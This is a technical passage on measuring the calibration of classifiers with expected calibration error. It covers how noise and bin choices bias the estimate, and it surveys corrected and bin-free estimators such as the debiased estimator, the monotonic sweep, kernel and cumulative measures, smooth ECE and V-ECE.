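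$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}}$$

The table gives this value in percentage points for p = 0.9. The true calibration error is zero in every cell.

| Bins | 200 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |

Halving the noise takes four times as many images or a quarter as many bins. The noise is also smaller when confidence is high. With 15 bins and 10,000 images, the size of the CIFAR test sets, the formula gives noise of 1.5 percentage points at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.3 at 0.99. A reported ECE of 1% can therefore be mostly noise for a network with low confidence and mostly real miscalibration for one with high confidence.

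Suppose every prediction has confidence p and is right with probability p, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated. If each bin holds a single prediction, the gap is 1 − p when the prediction is right and p when it is wrong. The expected ECE is then p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), or 18 percentage points at p = 0.9. A larger test set does not reduce this error if the number of bins grows just as fast. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, call this a noise floor. They prove that for perfectly calibrated predictions, the expected binned error stays above a fixed positive number if the bins keep getting narrower while the number of predictions per bin stays bounded over some range of scores. They weight bins by width instead of by number of predictions, but the single-prediction example shows the same effect in ordinary ECE.

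The formula has limits:

- It relies on the normal approximation, which needs a reasonable number of both right and wrong answers in each bin. With 200 images in 15 bins and p = 0.9, the exact binomial calculation gives 6.7 points instead of 6.6. With one prediction per bin, the formula gives 24 points instead of the correct 18.
- High confidence makes the approximation worse, because errors are rare. For a bin of 100 predictions at confidence 0.999, the formula gives 0.25 points, while the exact value is 0.18.
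- It assumes equal counts and similar confidences. Equal-width bins usually hold very different numbers of predictions, so one has to calculate the expected gap for each bin from its own count and confidence, and then take the weighted sum.
- It gives an average over many test sets. The ECE from any one test set may be higher or lower.

The expected squared gap in a bin is exactly p(1 − p)/nₘ, with no normal approximation needed, and the weighted sum over M bins is Mp(1 − p)/n. Kumar and colleagues likewise describe each bin as adding a bias on the order of 1/n, for a total on the order of M/n.

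Finite data also biases ECE upward for networks that are not calibrated. Futami and Fujisawa prove, for two-class problems, that the average ECE over possible test sets is never below the binned error, again because an average of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. They also prove that with equal-width bins, the average distance between ECE and the binned error is at most √(2M ln 2/n). With 15 bins and 10,000 images, this limit is 4.6 points, about five times the 0.9 points in the table, but it grows with M/n in the same way and holds for any calibration curve.

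### Why well-calibrated networks have the largest upward bias

Suppose a bin has a real gap of 10 points and chance moves the measured gap by 2 points in either direction. The measured gap is then 8 or 12, and the average is still 10. If the real gap is zero, the measured gap is −2 or +2. Taking the absolute value turns both into 2, so the chance errors no longer cancel and the average is 2 instead of zero.

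Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding bias, because taking the absolute value folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half. They study medical prediction models with smoothed calibration curves, but the same calculation applies to one bin. If the real gap has size e and the measured gap is normal with standard deviation σ, the average absolute value is

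$$\mu = 2\sigma\,\varphi(r) + e\,\big(1 - 2\,\Phi(-r)\big)$$

where r = e/σ is the real gap measured in standard deviations, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At e = 0, this reduces to the 0.80σ used above. The bias, μ − e, falls to 0.17σ when the real gap is one standard deviation and to 0.02σ when it is two. In one of their illustrations, a real gap of 0.010 appears as 0.025 on average, while a real gap of 0.045 appears as 0.047.

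The next table applies the formula to 1,000 predictions with confidences near 0.9, split into 15 equal-mass bins. The network is equally overconfident in every bin, so no underconfidence offsets the overconfidence. All values except accuracy are in percentage points.

| Accuracy | True calibration error | Average ECE | Upward bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.88 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
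| 0.85 | 5 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 10.1 | 0.1 |

The bias shrinks even though σ grows slightly as accuracy falls. Roelofs and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where the bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models.

This distorts comparisons between good networks. The first two rows differ by 2 points in true calibration error but by only 0.7 points in average ECE. If a method removed the last 2 points of miscalibration, the average ECE would therefore show only about a third of the improvement, and variation between test sets could easily hide it. The distortion is smaller between the last two rows, where a true difference of 5 points appears as 4.5.

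Comparisons across test sets of different sizes are also unreliable. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists as a drawback that ECE falls as the test set grows, even if calibration stays the same. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that a model equally well calibrated for two groups of patients will therefore tend to look worse for the smaller group, which affects assessments of fairness.

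An ECE above zero is therefore not evidence of miscalibration, as Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*. One has to compare it with the value that noise alone would produce. The formula gives a rough estimate of that value. Kull and colleagues' method of drawing artificial labels from a network's own probabilities gives a better one, because it uses the actual confidences and bins. One can also use an estimator that subtracts the noise.

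### Both biases in one network

Futami and Fujisawa conclude that the average ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true calibration error. The network from the start of this section shows why. Half its predictions have confidence 0.81 and accuracy 0.91, and the other half have confidence 0.89 and accuracy 0.79, so its true calibration error is 10 points. On 1,000 test images, a single bin gives an average ECE of about 0.9 points, all of it noise. Two bins with a boundary at 0.85 give almost exactly 10 points, and one prediction per bin gives 26.

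## Choosing the number and placement of bins

Computing ECE requires choosing the number of bins, M, and a rule for placing their boundaries. Most papers follow Guo and colleagues and use 15 equal-width bins. Using too few bins lets gaps of opposite sign cancel within a bin, while using too many leaves so few samples in each that ECE mostly measures noise.

### From one bin to one bin per prediction

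Suppose a network's confidences are spread evenly between 0.85 and 0.95, but it is right 90% of the time at every confidence level. It is underconfident below 0.90 and overconfident above, and its true calibration error is 2.5 percentage points. The table gives the network's average ECE, in percentage points, when every bin holds the same number of predictions.

| Bins | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
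|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| One per image | 18.0 | 18.0 |

With one bin, the errors in the two halves cancel, and the measured ECE is only noise. Ten or 15 bins separate the halves. This brings ECE close to the true value on 10,000 images, but on 1,000 images noise adds about one percentage point. With 100 bins and 1,000 images, each bin holds only ten predictions, and the average ECE is three times the true value.

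When every prediction has its own bin, ECE no longer measures calibration, and it can be lower for an overconfident network than for a calibrated one. A network that is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 18 percentage points if its confidence is always 0.90, but 10 points if its confidence is always 1.00.

Splitting bins without moving the existing boundaries never increases the cancellation between positive and negative gaps, whether the gaps are real or due to chance. By the triangle inequality, ECE on a given test set therefore rises or stays the same. This applies when going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins, but not from 10 to 15, which moves some of the boundaries and so can also lower ECE.

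*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) measured the ECE of 117,702 convolutional networks using nine bin counts from 5 to 500. ECE rose with the number of bins, and it rose faster after temperature scaling, doubling at 100 bins and quintupling at 500. The ranking of the networks by ECE at 500 bins was almost unrelated to the ranking at a small number of bins. Noise is the likely cause, because temperature scaling removes much of the real error. Noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, so it should grow by a factor of about 2.2 between 100 and 500 bins, and the measured ECE grew by a factor of about 2.5.

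### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Equal-width bins each cover the same range of confidence, whether or not they contain any predictions. In modern image classifiers, most predictions are near the top of the confidence scale. These networks are right on most test images, so high confidence is often justified. Cross-entropy training also encourages high confidence, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct class rises, even after the network classifies a training image correctly.

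Roelofs and colleagues fitted smooth curves to the confidences of several networks. For ResNets, the curves place about 93% of CIFAR-10 predictions in the highest of 15 equal-width bins, which starts at 0.933, compared with about 77% on CIFAR-100 and 59% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the other 14 bins would share about 70 of every 1,000 images, an average of five each. Equal-width bins are therefore too wide where most predictions lie and too sparsely filled everywhere else. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) note in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that when a paper uses 10 to 20 bins, one or two typically contribute most of the ECE.

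Equal-mass binning sorts the predictions by confidence and splits them into M groups of n/M. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the lowest of 15 such bins would cover everything up to about 0.93, and the other 14 would divide the narrow range above it. In the example at the start of this section, two thirds of the predictions fall in a single one of the 15 equal-width bins, from 0.867 to 0.933. Their gaps cancel, so even with unlimited data the ECE would be 1.4 points instead of 2.5. With 15 equal-mass bins, it would be almost 2.5 points.

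Equal-mass bins have drawbacks too. The lowest bin can be very wide, as Nixon and colleagues acknowledge, and overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel inside it. The boundaries also depend on the predictions, so two networks tested on the same images get different bins.

Equal-mass bins also work badly when many predictions share the same confidence, because no boundary can separate them. This happens with language models that state their confidence as a number, since they tend to use only a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) computed ECE both ways, with ten bins, on answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test. When the models used a scale from 0 to 100, the two results differed by up to 3.7 percentage points on identical predictions. With a scale from 0 to 20, the difference was typically below one point.

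When class-wise ECE is computed over 120 classes, a network gives any one class a probability near zero on almost every image, so nearly all the equal-mass bins for that class lie close to zero. The top bin covers most of the remaining range. Tao and colleagues suspect that this is why class-wise ECE with equal-mass bins correlated negatively with other widely accepted measures on a 120-class version of ImageNet. They found less of a problem on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

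### Simulations with a known true error

Nobody knows the true calibration error of a real network, so real test sets cannot show which bins give the most accurate estimate. Roelofs and colleagues therefore simulated networks whose true error they could calculate. They started from the published outputs of ten networks: four architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the same four on CIFAR-100, and two networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they recorded the confidence of every prediction and whether it was correct, then fitted two curves.

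The first curve, a beta distribution, describes how often each confidence occurs. The second gives the accuracy at each confidence and was selected from several simple families, all of which assume that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Together, the two curves determine the true calibration error. Each simulation drew n artificial confidences from the first curve, marked each prediction correct with the probability given by the second, and computed the binned error. The average over 1,000 simulations was then compared with the true error.

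All the figures use squared gaps, whereas ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps. Both biases also affect absolute gaps, so the general pattern should carry over to ordinary ECE, but the best number of bins may differ.

The simulated networks only approximate the real ones. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the binned error was 6.7% on the real outputs and averaged 8.4% in the simulations. The largest difference was for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, with 23.1% on the real outputs and 19.7% in the simulations. The fitted curves are also smooth, so they leave out any irregular gaps between confidence and accuracy in the real networks that could cancel within a bin.

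With equal-width bins and the CIFAR-10 ResNet curves, the estimate could be too high or too low, and adding bins did not always improve it. The number of bins that gave the smallest bias grew with the sample size. A larger test set can fill more bins before noise outweighs the benefit of finer resolution. The variance of the estimate fell as the sample grew but did not clearly depend on the number of bins.

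Equal-mass bins had lower bias than equal-width bins on all three datasets, both for the standard estimate and for two corrected versions. One of these, the "monotonic sweep" introduced in the same paper, chooses the number of bins automatically. The advantage of equal-mass bins was smaller on ImageNet, where confidences are less concentrated near 1.

In further simulations, small test sets gave unreliable estimates of calibration error. With 200 predictions and equal-width bins, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed. With 5,000 predictions, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated network could still be 2 percentage points too high. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needed more than 10,000 predictions to detect a true error of 2%. With fewer than 500, it reliably detected only errors above 10%.

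The bias can also lead researchers to choose the wrong correction method. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues compared three ways to correct confidence after training. Choosing by the standard binned estimate gave the same method as choosing by the error calculated from fitted curves for only three networks, while choosing by the monotonic sweep did so for seven. The fitted curves are also estimates, so this comparison is less conclusive than the simulations.

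### How bins and norms change the ranking of methods

Researchers usually compute ECE to compare methods, so a bias that affected every method equally would do little harm. Nixon and colleagues tested whether the ranking survives a change of measure. They varied five choices, each with two options:

- equal-width or equal-mass bins
- the top class only or all class probabilities
- classes pooled or measured separately
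- all probabilities or only those above 0.01
- absolute or squared gaps, a choice known as the norm

This gave 32 measures, which they used to rank eight correction methods applied to one wide residual network on CIFAR-10.

The rankings changed sharply with the metric. Temperature scaling ranked first under ordinary ECE, which uses equal-width bins and absolute gaps, but fifth when only the binning was changed to equal-mass. Squaring the gaps changed neither rank, but it did affect other methods. Under a metric that used equal-width bins and measured the top-class predictions separately for each class, class-conditional histogram binning ranked first with absolute gaps and last with squared gaps.

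These orderings are for one network and don't show how large the gaps between methods were. Some of the methods may have been too close for 10,000 test images to separate, so noise could account for part of the difference between the orderings. Even so, papers that report only one of these measures could rank different methods first, depending on which measure they report.

The paper also recomputes each measure with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins and checks how well the resulting rankings agree, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average agreement was 0.59 for equal-mass bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins. It was 0.54 for absolute gaps and 0.43 for squared gaps. The paper nevertheless recommends squared gaps, partly because of another experiment in which different measures ranked ten networks per dataset. In that experiment, squared gaps gave better agreement on CIFAR-10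 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, but worse agreement on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Equal-width bins agreed slightly better than equal-mass bins on all three datasets. The case for equal-mass bins therefore rests on their lower bias and their stability when the number of bins changes, and the evidence on whether to use absolute or squared gaps is mixed.

Using the same type of bin for fitting and testing can also make a method look better calibrated than it is. Nixon and colleagues chose the temperature by minimising various calibration measures and then computed ordinary ECE, which uses equal-width bins. On CIFAR-10, the average ECE was 0.010 when the minimised measure also used equal-width bins and 0.018 when it used equal-mass bins.

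The same problem affects comparisons between architectures. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) warn that different bin sizes can lead to opposite conclusions about how accuracy relates to calibration. They used 100 equal-mass bins on 40,000 images, 80% of the ImageNet validation set. With 400 images per bin, a perfectly calibrated network with confidences near 0.9 would have an average ECE of about 1.2 points from noise alone, though the figure is lower if many confidences are close to 1. Some of their networks had an ECE of about 1.8 points after temperature scaling, so noise may account for a good part of it. Their main results also held for other versions of ECE, the Brier score and the likelihood.

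### The cube-root rule

Futami and Fujisawa give a theoretical basis for choosing M. Adding their limits on the two biases gives, for equal-width bins,

$$\text{average distance from the true error} \;\le\; \frac{1+L}{M} + \sqrt{\frac{2M\ln 2}{n}}$$

where L is the most that accuracy can change per unit of confidence. The first term covers what the bins can hide and falls as M grows. The second covers noise and rises. Setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives the value that minimises the sum:

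$$M = \left(\frac{2(1+L)^2}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/3} n^{1/3}$$

The best number of bins, M, therefore grows with the cube root of the test set size, and the bound shrinks as n^(−1/3). With eight times as many images, the best M doubles and the bound halves. If we ignore the constant factor, the rule gives 10 bins for 1,000 images and about 22 for 10,000, so the usual 15 is reasonable for test sets in this range.

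In practice, however, the constant L is unknown. With L = 1, the formula gives 23 and 49 bins instead of 10 and 22, and with L = 10, it gives 70 and 152. The bound is also loose. At n = 10,000, L = 1 and 49 bins, it is about 12 percentage points, far more than the errors researchers usually want to measure. The proof covers only two-class problems and absolute gaps. The formula is best used as a guide to how M should grow with n.

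Futami and Fujisawa prove a bound of the same order for equal-mass bins as for equal-width bins, but with larger constants, so the theory gives no reason to prefer equal-mass bins. This does not contradict the simulations of Roelofs and colleagues, because the bounds hold for every distribution of confidences, while the simulations used the skewed distributions that real networks produce.

The best M also depends on the error being measured. A perfectly calibrated network has no gaps for wide bins to average out, so extra bins add only noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that four bins or fewer were best in that case, at every sample size they plotted. Estimators that subtract the noise can use more bins. For one such estimator, which squares the gaps, Sun and colleagues derive an M of n^(2/5) under a similar smoothness assumption, or about 40 bins for 10,000 images, again up to a constant.

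*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) used the cube-root rule to choose 14 bins for its 3,000 test examples, since the cube root of 3,000 is about 14.4. It reports that ECE can differ significantly between 10 and 14 bins, but switching to 14 did not change the outcome of its comparison with temperature scaling.

### What to report

A paper that reports an ECE should state the number and type of bins, the number of test examples, and whether the gaps are absolute or squared. Without these details, readers cannot reproduce the value or judge how much of it is noise. The paper should also report the signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which needs no bins and shows whether the network is overconfident or underconfident overall.

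The paper should also report a noise floor, which is the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated network would have with the same confidences and bins. Averaging the ECE over many sets of artificial labels, drawn as Kull and colleagues did, gives the noise floor. Without it, rankings on small test sets can be misleading. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) found that with little data, a perfectly calibrated model can have a higher measured calibration error than a mediocre one.

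A paper should report ECE for several bin counts M, chosen before seeing the results. A complete report might read: "ECE was 1.9% with 15 equal-mass bins on 10,000 images (noise floor 0.9%), 1.8% with 5 bins and 2.3% with 50. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 1.8 points." The small change between 5 and 15 bins suggests the estimate is sound, and the rise at 50 is about what noise would add. If ECE grew in proportion to √M from the start, it would be mostly noise. A jump between one bin and ten, followed by a plateau, would suggest real gaps between confidence and accuracy that cancel in a single bin.

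*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) ran such a check on calibration methods for networks that label every pixel of an image, recomputing ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. ECE changed little for most methods, and their ranking was stable. Each image supplies a prediction for every pixel, so ECE is probably much less noisy here than in a test with one prediction per image. A related measure that gives every non-empty bin the same weight, regardless of how many predictions it holds, was more sensitive to the number of bins.

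Many papers compute error bars for ECE with the bootstrap, which recomputes ECE on random resamples of the test set. Sun and colleagues found in simulations that these intervals contain the true value too rarely when the calibration error is small. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval was 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration. Their own method gave an interval of 0 to 8.3%, which is compatible with perfect calibration.

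## Estimators that correct the bias or avoid bins

Noise raises ordinary ECE, and gaps between confidence and accuracy that cancel inside a bin lower it. Like ECE, the estimators below use n test predictions, each with a confidence cᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 if not. Some of them measure something other than the average gap.

### Subtracting the noise

On average, the squared gap in a bin equals the real squared gap plus the variance of the bin's accuracy. The debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of that variance. Bröcker and the team of Ferro and Fricker published versions of it for weather forecasts in 2012, and Kumar and colleagues applied it to neural networks. With nₘ predictions in bin m, it is

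$$\widehat{\text{CE}^2} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\left[\big(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(B_m)\,\big(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\big)}{n_m - 1}\right]$$

If all predictions in a bin have the same confidence, the subtracted term on average equals the noise exactly. In the worked example with 100 predictions, the mean squared gap is 0.0073. Subtracting the correction of 0.0061 leaves 0.0012, so the root-mean-square error falls from 0.085 to 0.035. In the lowest bin, which has only 20 predictions, the correction is about five times the squared gap, so the bin's contribution becomes negative.

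Kumar and colleagues prove that the debiased estimator needs fewer test examples. To get within 50% of the true squared calibration error of a model with B possible outputs, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to B for the uncorrected estimator, but with √B for the debiased one, because its remaining errors partly cancel across bins. They also tested both estimators on a CIFAR-10 network that they had recalibrated and restricted to 10 or 100 output values per class. They drew 1,000 random samples from 7,000 held-out images and compared each estimate with the error on all 7,000. The debiased estimates were much closer to that error, especially with small samples or 100 output values.

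The method has three weaknesses:

- It does not find gaps that cancel inside a bin. The guarantee above avoids this problem only because it covers models with a finite set of outputs, each of which gets its own bin. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest changing the model itself, by replacing each confidence with the average for its bin. This makes the error measurable but discards the differences in confidence within each bin.
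- The estimate can be negative. For a perfectly calibrated network it averages zero, so it often falls below zero, and replacing negative values with zero brings back some upward bias.
- It applies to squared gaps. Kumar and colleagues also propose a correction for absolute gaps, which worked well in their experiments, but they have no proof for it.

### The monotonic sweep

Roelofs and colleagues keep the ordinary binned formula but choose the number of bins from the data. Their method, the monotonic sweep, increases the number of equal-mass bins one at a time, starting from one. It stops when a bin has lower accuracy than the bin just below it in confidence, and returns the calibration error for the previous number of bins.

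The method assumes that a network's real accuracy never falls as its confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues argue that training with cross-entropy should produce this pattern given enough data, so they treat any observed fall as noise. The sweep uses as many bins as the data appear to support, which limits cancellation, and stops there to limit noise. It has no settings to tune and needs little computation.

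In their simulations of realistic networks, the sweep had an average absolute bias about 31% lower than the debiased estimator with 15 equal-mass bins. The sweep's advantage was largest on small test sets. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated networks, because the sweep tends to choose too many bins for them.

In the ten-network comparison described earlier, the sweep selected the same recalibration method as the fitted curves seven times, and ordinary ECE did so three times. The three candidates were temperature scaling, histogram binning (which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin) and isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function). A random pick would match about a third of the time, so ordinary ECE did no better than chance. The table shows the matches by dataset.

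| Dataset | Networks | Ordinary ECE agrees | Sweep agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 0 | 0 |

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The two estimates differed in agreement on only four networks, and all four favoured the sweep. That would happen one time in 16 if each were a coin toss. The fitted curves also rest on the sweep's main assumption, that accuracy never falls as confidence rises.

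When the assumption is false, the sweep can miss large errors. The network from the earlier example is right 91% of the time at confidence 0.81 and 79% of the time at 0.89. Two bins would show accuracy falling, so the sweep would almost always stop at one bin. On 1,000 images it would report an error of about 1 point, while the true error is 10. The sweep can also fail when a network has the same accuracy at every confidence, because chance alone makes it stop at one bin about half the time.

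### Kernel estimates

A kernel estimate replaces bins with a weighted average. To estimate accuracy at confidence t, it uses all the predictions but gives more weight to those with confidence near t:

$$\hat\mu(t) = \frac{\sum_i K_\sigma(t, c_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K_\sigma(t, c_i)}$$

The kernel K is usually a bell-shaped curve, and its width σ is called the bandwidth. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 0.05, a prediction 0.05 away from t has 61% of the weight of one at t, and a prediction 0.10 away has 14%. The average absolute difference between μ̂ and confidence is an estimate of the true calibration error.

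Kernel density estimation removes the sharp bin boundaries, but a narrow bandwidth makes the estimate noisy and a wide one lets overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. Roelofs and colleagues tested a kernel density estimator proposed by Zhang and colleagues in 2020. Of all the estimators they tested, it had the smallest bias on perfectly calibrated networks but by far the largest on realistic ones. They suggest that its kernel and its rule for choosing the bandwidth suited the artificial data in the original paper, where confidences were distributed very differently from those of image classifiers.

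Kernel estimators can also be applied to the full probability vector, where bins are impractical. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* describes an estimator that uses a Dirichlet kernel, a weighting function for vectors whose entries sum to one. In *V-ECE*'s tests, this estimator overestimated the calibration error in 99% of the multiclass trials.

Kernel calibration error, which Widmann and colleagues introduced in 2019, has a similar name but does not estimate the accuracy curve at all. For top-class confidence, it takes pairs of different predictions and averages the product of their residuals, weighted by how similar their confidences are:

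$$\widehat{\text{KCE}^2} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(c_i, c_j)\,(y_i - c_i)(y_j - c_j)$$

If the network is calibrated, the residuals average zero at every confidence, and so do the products. If it is overconfident in some range, pairs from that range tend to have negative residuals, whose product is positive. This estimate of the squared error has no noise bias. However, 10,000 images form about 50 million pairs, and the result depends on the kernel k. As *V-ECE* points out, the estimate is a different measure from the average gap, so a value of 0.03 does not mean that confidence is off by 3 points.

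### Cumulative differences

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid both bins and bandwidths. They sort the predictions by confidence and keep a running total of the residuals:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i - c_i)$$

A graph of this total is flat where the network is calibrated, falls where it is overconfident and rises where it is underconfident. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure is the graph's largest distance from zero. The Kuiper measure is the difference between the graph's highest and lowest points, including its starting value of zero.

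In the worked example, the network had 1 more correct answer than expected in the lowest bin, 1.5 fewer in the middle bin and 5.5 fewer in the top bin. As a fraction of all predictions, the running total is therefore 0.01, −0.005 and −0.06 at the ends of the bins. These three points give a Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure of 0.06 and a Kuiper measure of 0.07, compared with an ECE of 0.08.

Noise affects these measures less because they add up residuals before taking an absolute value. For a perfectly calibrated network and a large test set, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure averages about 1.25σ and the Kuiper measure about 1.60σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the final total. With 10,000 images at confidences near 0.9, they average 0.4 and 0.5 points, while ECE with 15 bins averages 0.9. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that both measures approach zero for calibrated networks as the test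 set grows, and stay above zero for miscalibrated ones.

Gaps of opposite sign still partly offset each other in both measures. For the network with gaps of +10 points in the lower half of its predictions and −10 in the upper half, the running total rises to 0.05 and then returns to zero, so with unlimited data both measures give 5 points, half the true calibration error. Both would be smaller still if the gaps changed sign more often. They are therefore better for testing whether a network is calibrated than for estimating the average gap.

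Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues applied the method to an 18-layer network and the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. Within single classes of about 1,300 images, binned errors varied greatly with the number of bins. On the full set, they were fairly stable from 8 to 1,024 bins, but only the cumulative graph clearly showed that predictions with confidence of at least 0.97, a third of the total, were well calibrated. Because the network had been trained on these images, the results are useful for comparing the measures but don't show how well the network is calibrated on new images.

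### Smooth ECE

The true calibration error can jump when the predictions change only slightly, and more data cannot fix this. Suppose half of all images are cats and a model gives every image a cat probability of 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated. If each prediction moves by 0.001 towards the right label, cats get 0.501 and the other images get 0.499. Every image with a prediction of 0.501 is then a cat, and no image with a prediction of 0.499 is, so the gap is 0.499 in both groups. The calibration error has jumped from zero to 0.499, although the predictions became slightly better.

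Whether binned ECE shows this jump depends on the bin boundaries. Ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 0.5 that separates the two groups, so ECE rises to 0.499. With 15 equal-width bins, both groups fall in the same bin, from 0.467 to 0.533, and ECE stays at zero.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, propose a measure without such jumps. They smooth the residuals with a Gaussian kernel and add up the absolute values of the result:

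$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\right| dt$$

The kernel reflects at 0 and 1, so no weight is lost beyond the ends of the scale. The method sets the bandwidth σ automatically. Increasing σ never increases smECE_σ, so the two are equal at exactly one value, which a simple search finds. That value is the smooth ECE. In the cat example it is about 0.02 after the change, compared with a true calibration error of 0.499.

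In a demonstration by Błasiok and Nakkiran, changing predictions by at most 0.05 raised ECE with 20 bins from 0.06 to 0.31, while smooth ECE stayed nearly constant.

Smooth ECE approximates a different quantity, the distance to calibration, which is roughly the smallest average change in the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. If this distance is d, smooth ECE lies between d/2 and 2√d with unlimited data. A smooth ECE of 0.10 is therefore compatible with any distance from 0.0025 to 0.20.

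With unlimited data, smooth ECE also never exceeds the true calibration error, so it can understate the average gap. On a finite test set, noise still makes smooth ECE positive for a calibrated network. Błasiok and Nakkiran consider ordinary bins reasonable when a model outputs only a few distinct probabilities, as in rain forecasts given in multiples of 10%.

The cat example also depends on measuring the probability of one fixed class. If we measure top-class confidence, the same small change raises accuracy from 50% to 100% while confidence stays near 0.5. Smooth ECE then also jumps to 0.499, because the outcomes have changed along with the predictions.

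*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) reduced its test data to 5,000 points to draw the smooth diagram, because of memory limits. The diagram exposed the problems of one recalibration method but made histogram binning and isotonic regression harder to compare, since it showed only their calibration. The name "smooth ECE" can also mislead, because *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* uses it for a different metric, which smooths the outcomes instead of the residuals and has a fixed bandwidth of 0.01.

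### Confidence intervals

Sun and colleagues construct a confidence interval for the squared calibration error to show how much chance could have affected the estimate. They estimate the error by averaging the products of residuals from pairs of different predictions within each equal-width bin, then weighting the bins by size. If all predictions in a bin have the same confidence, their estimator equals the debiased estimator above.

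The difficulty is that the estimate behaves differently for calibrated and miscalibrated networks. Similarly, the square of a sample mean is typically of size 1/n when the true mean is zero, but varies around its true value by about 1/√n, which is much more, when the true mean is not zero. Sun and colleagues therefore start with the usual 95% confidence interval for a miscalibrated network, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. They then remove negative values and include zero when the estimate is small enough to be consistent with perfect calibration. Taking square roots gives an interval for the root-mean-square error.

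Under their formula, the 95% interval for a ten-class network with 10,000 test images and bins 0.025 wide includes zero unless the estimated root-mean-square error exceeds about 1.6 points. With 1,000 images, the threshold is about 5.2 points.

The interval is reliable only for large samples, and only if accuracy varies smoothly with confidence and the expected number of predictions in every bin grows with the sample size. The second condition is doubtful for image classifiers, whose low-confidence bins are often nearly empty. The theory also requires bins narrow enough to make cancellation negligible, which is impossible when too many class probabilities vary at once, so the theory does not cover the full ten-class vector on CIFAR-10.

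### V-ECE

*V-ECE* replaces the histogram with a fitted classifier. As explained earlier, estimating the average absolute gap requires only the sign of the gap at each confidence. The method has three steps:

1. Split the test predictions into five parts. On four of them, fit a model g that predicts accuracy from confidence. The default starts with temperature scaling and corrects it with gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees.
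2. For each prediction in the remaining part, check whether g puts the accuracy above or below the confidence. Count the residual as positive if above, and reverse its sign if below.
3. Repeat for each of the five parts and average the results.

For top-class confidence, the estimate is

$$\text{V-ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{sign}\big(g(c_i) - c_i\big)\,(y_i - c_i)$$

Ordinary ECE fits the same formula if g compares each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence. But ECE chooses each bin's sign using the predictions it then averages, so every chance gap counts as positive. V-ECE chooses the sign using other predictions, so chance gaps average out. A wrong sign can only lower the expected result. In the worked example, the right signs give 0.08, and a wrong sign for the lowest bin would give 0.06.

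V-ECE therefore never exceeds the true calibration error on average, although a single estimate can. It removes the upward bias but keeps a downward one, whose size depends on how well g finds the signs. The paper proves that no unbiased estimator exists even in a very simple setting. V-ECE can measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately, and it takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 predictions on a laptop.

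To test it, the researchers used 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers for tabular data. They fitted another model to estimate how each classifier's accuracy depended on its predictions, then drew new labels from that relationship, so they knew the true error. The two-class results are more relevant to ordinary ECE, which also compares one probability with a yes-or-no outcome.

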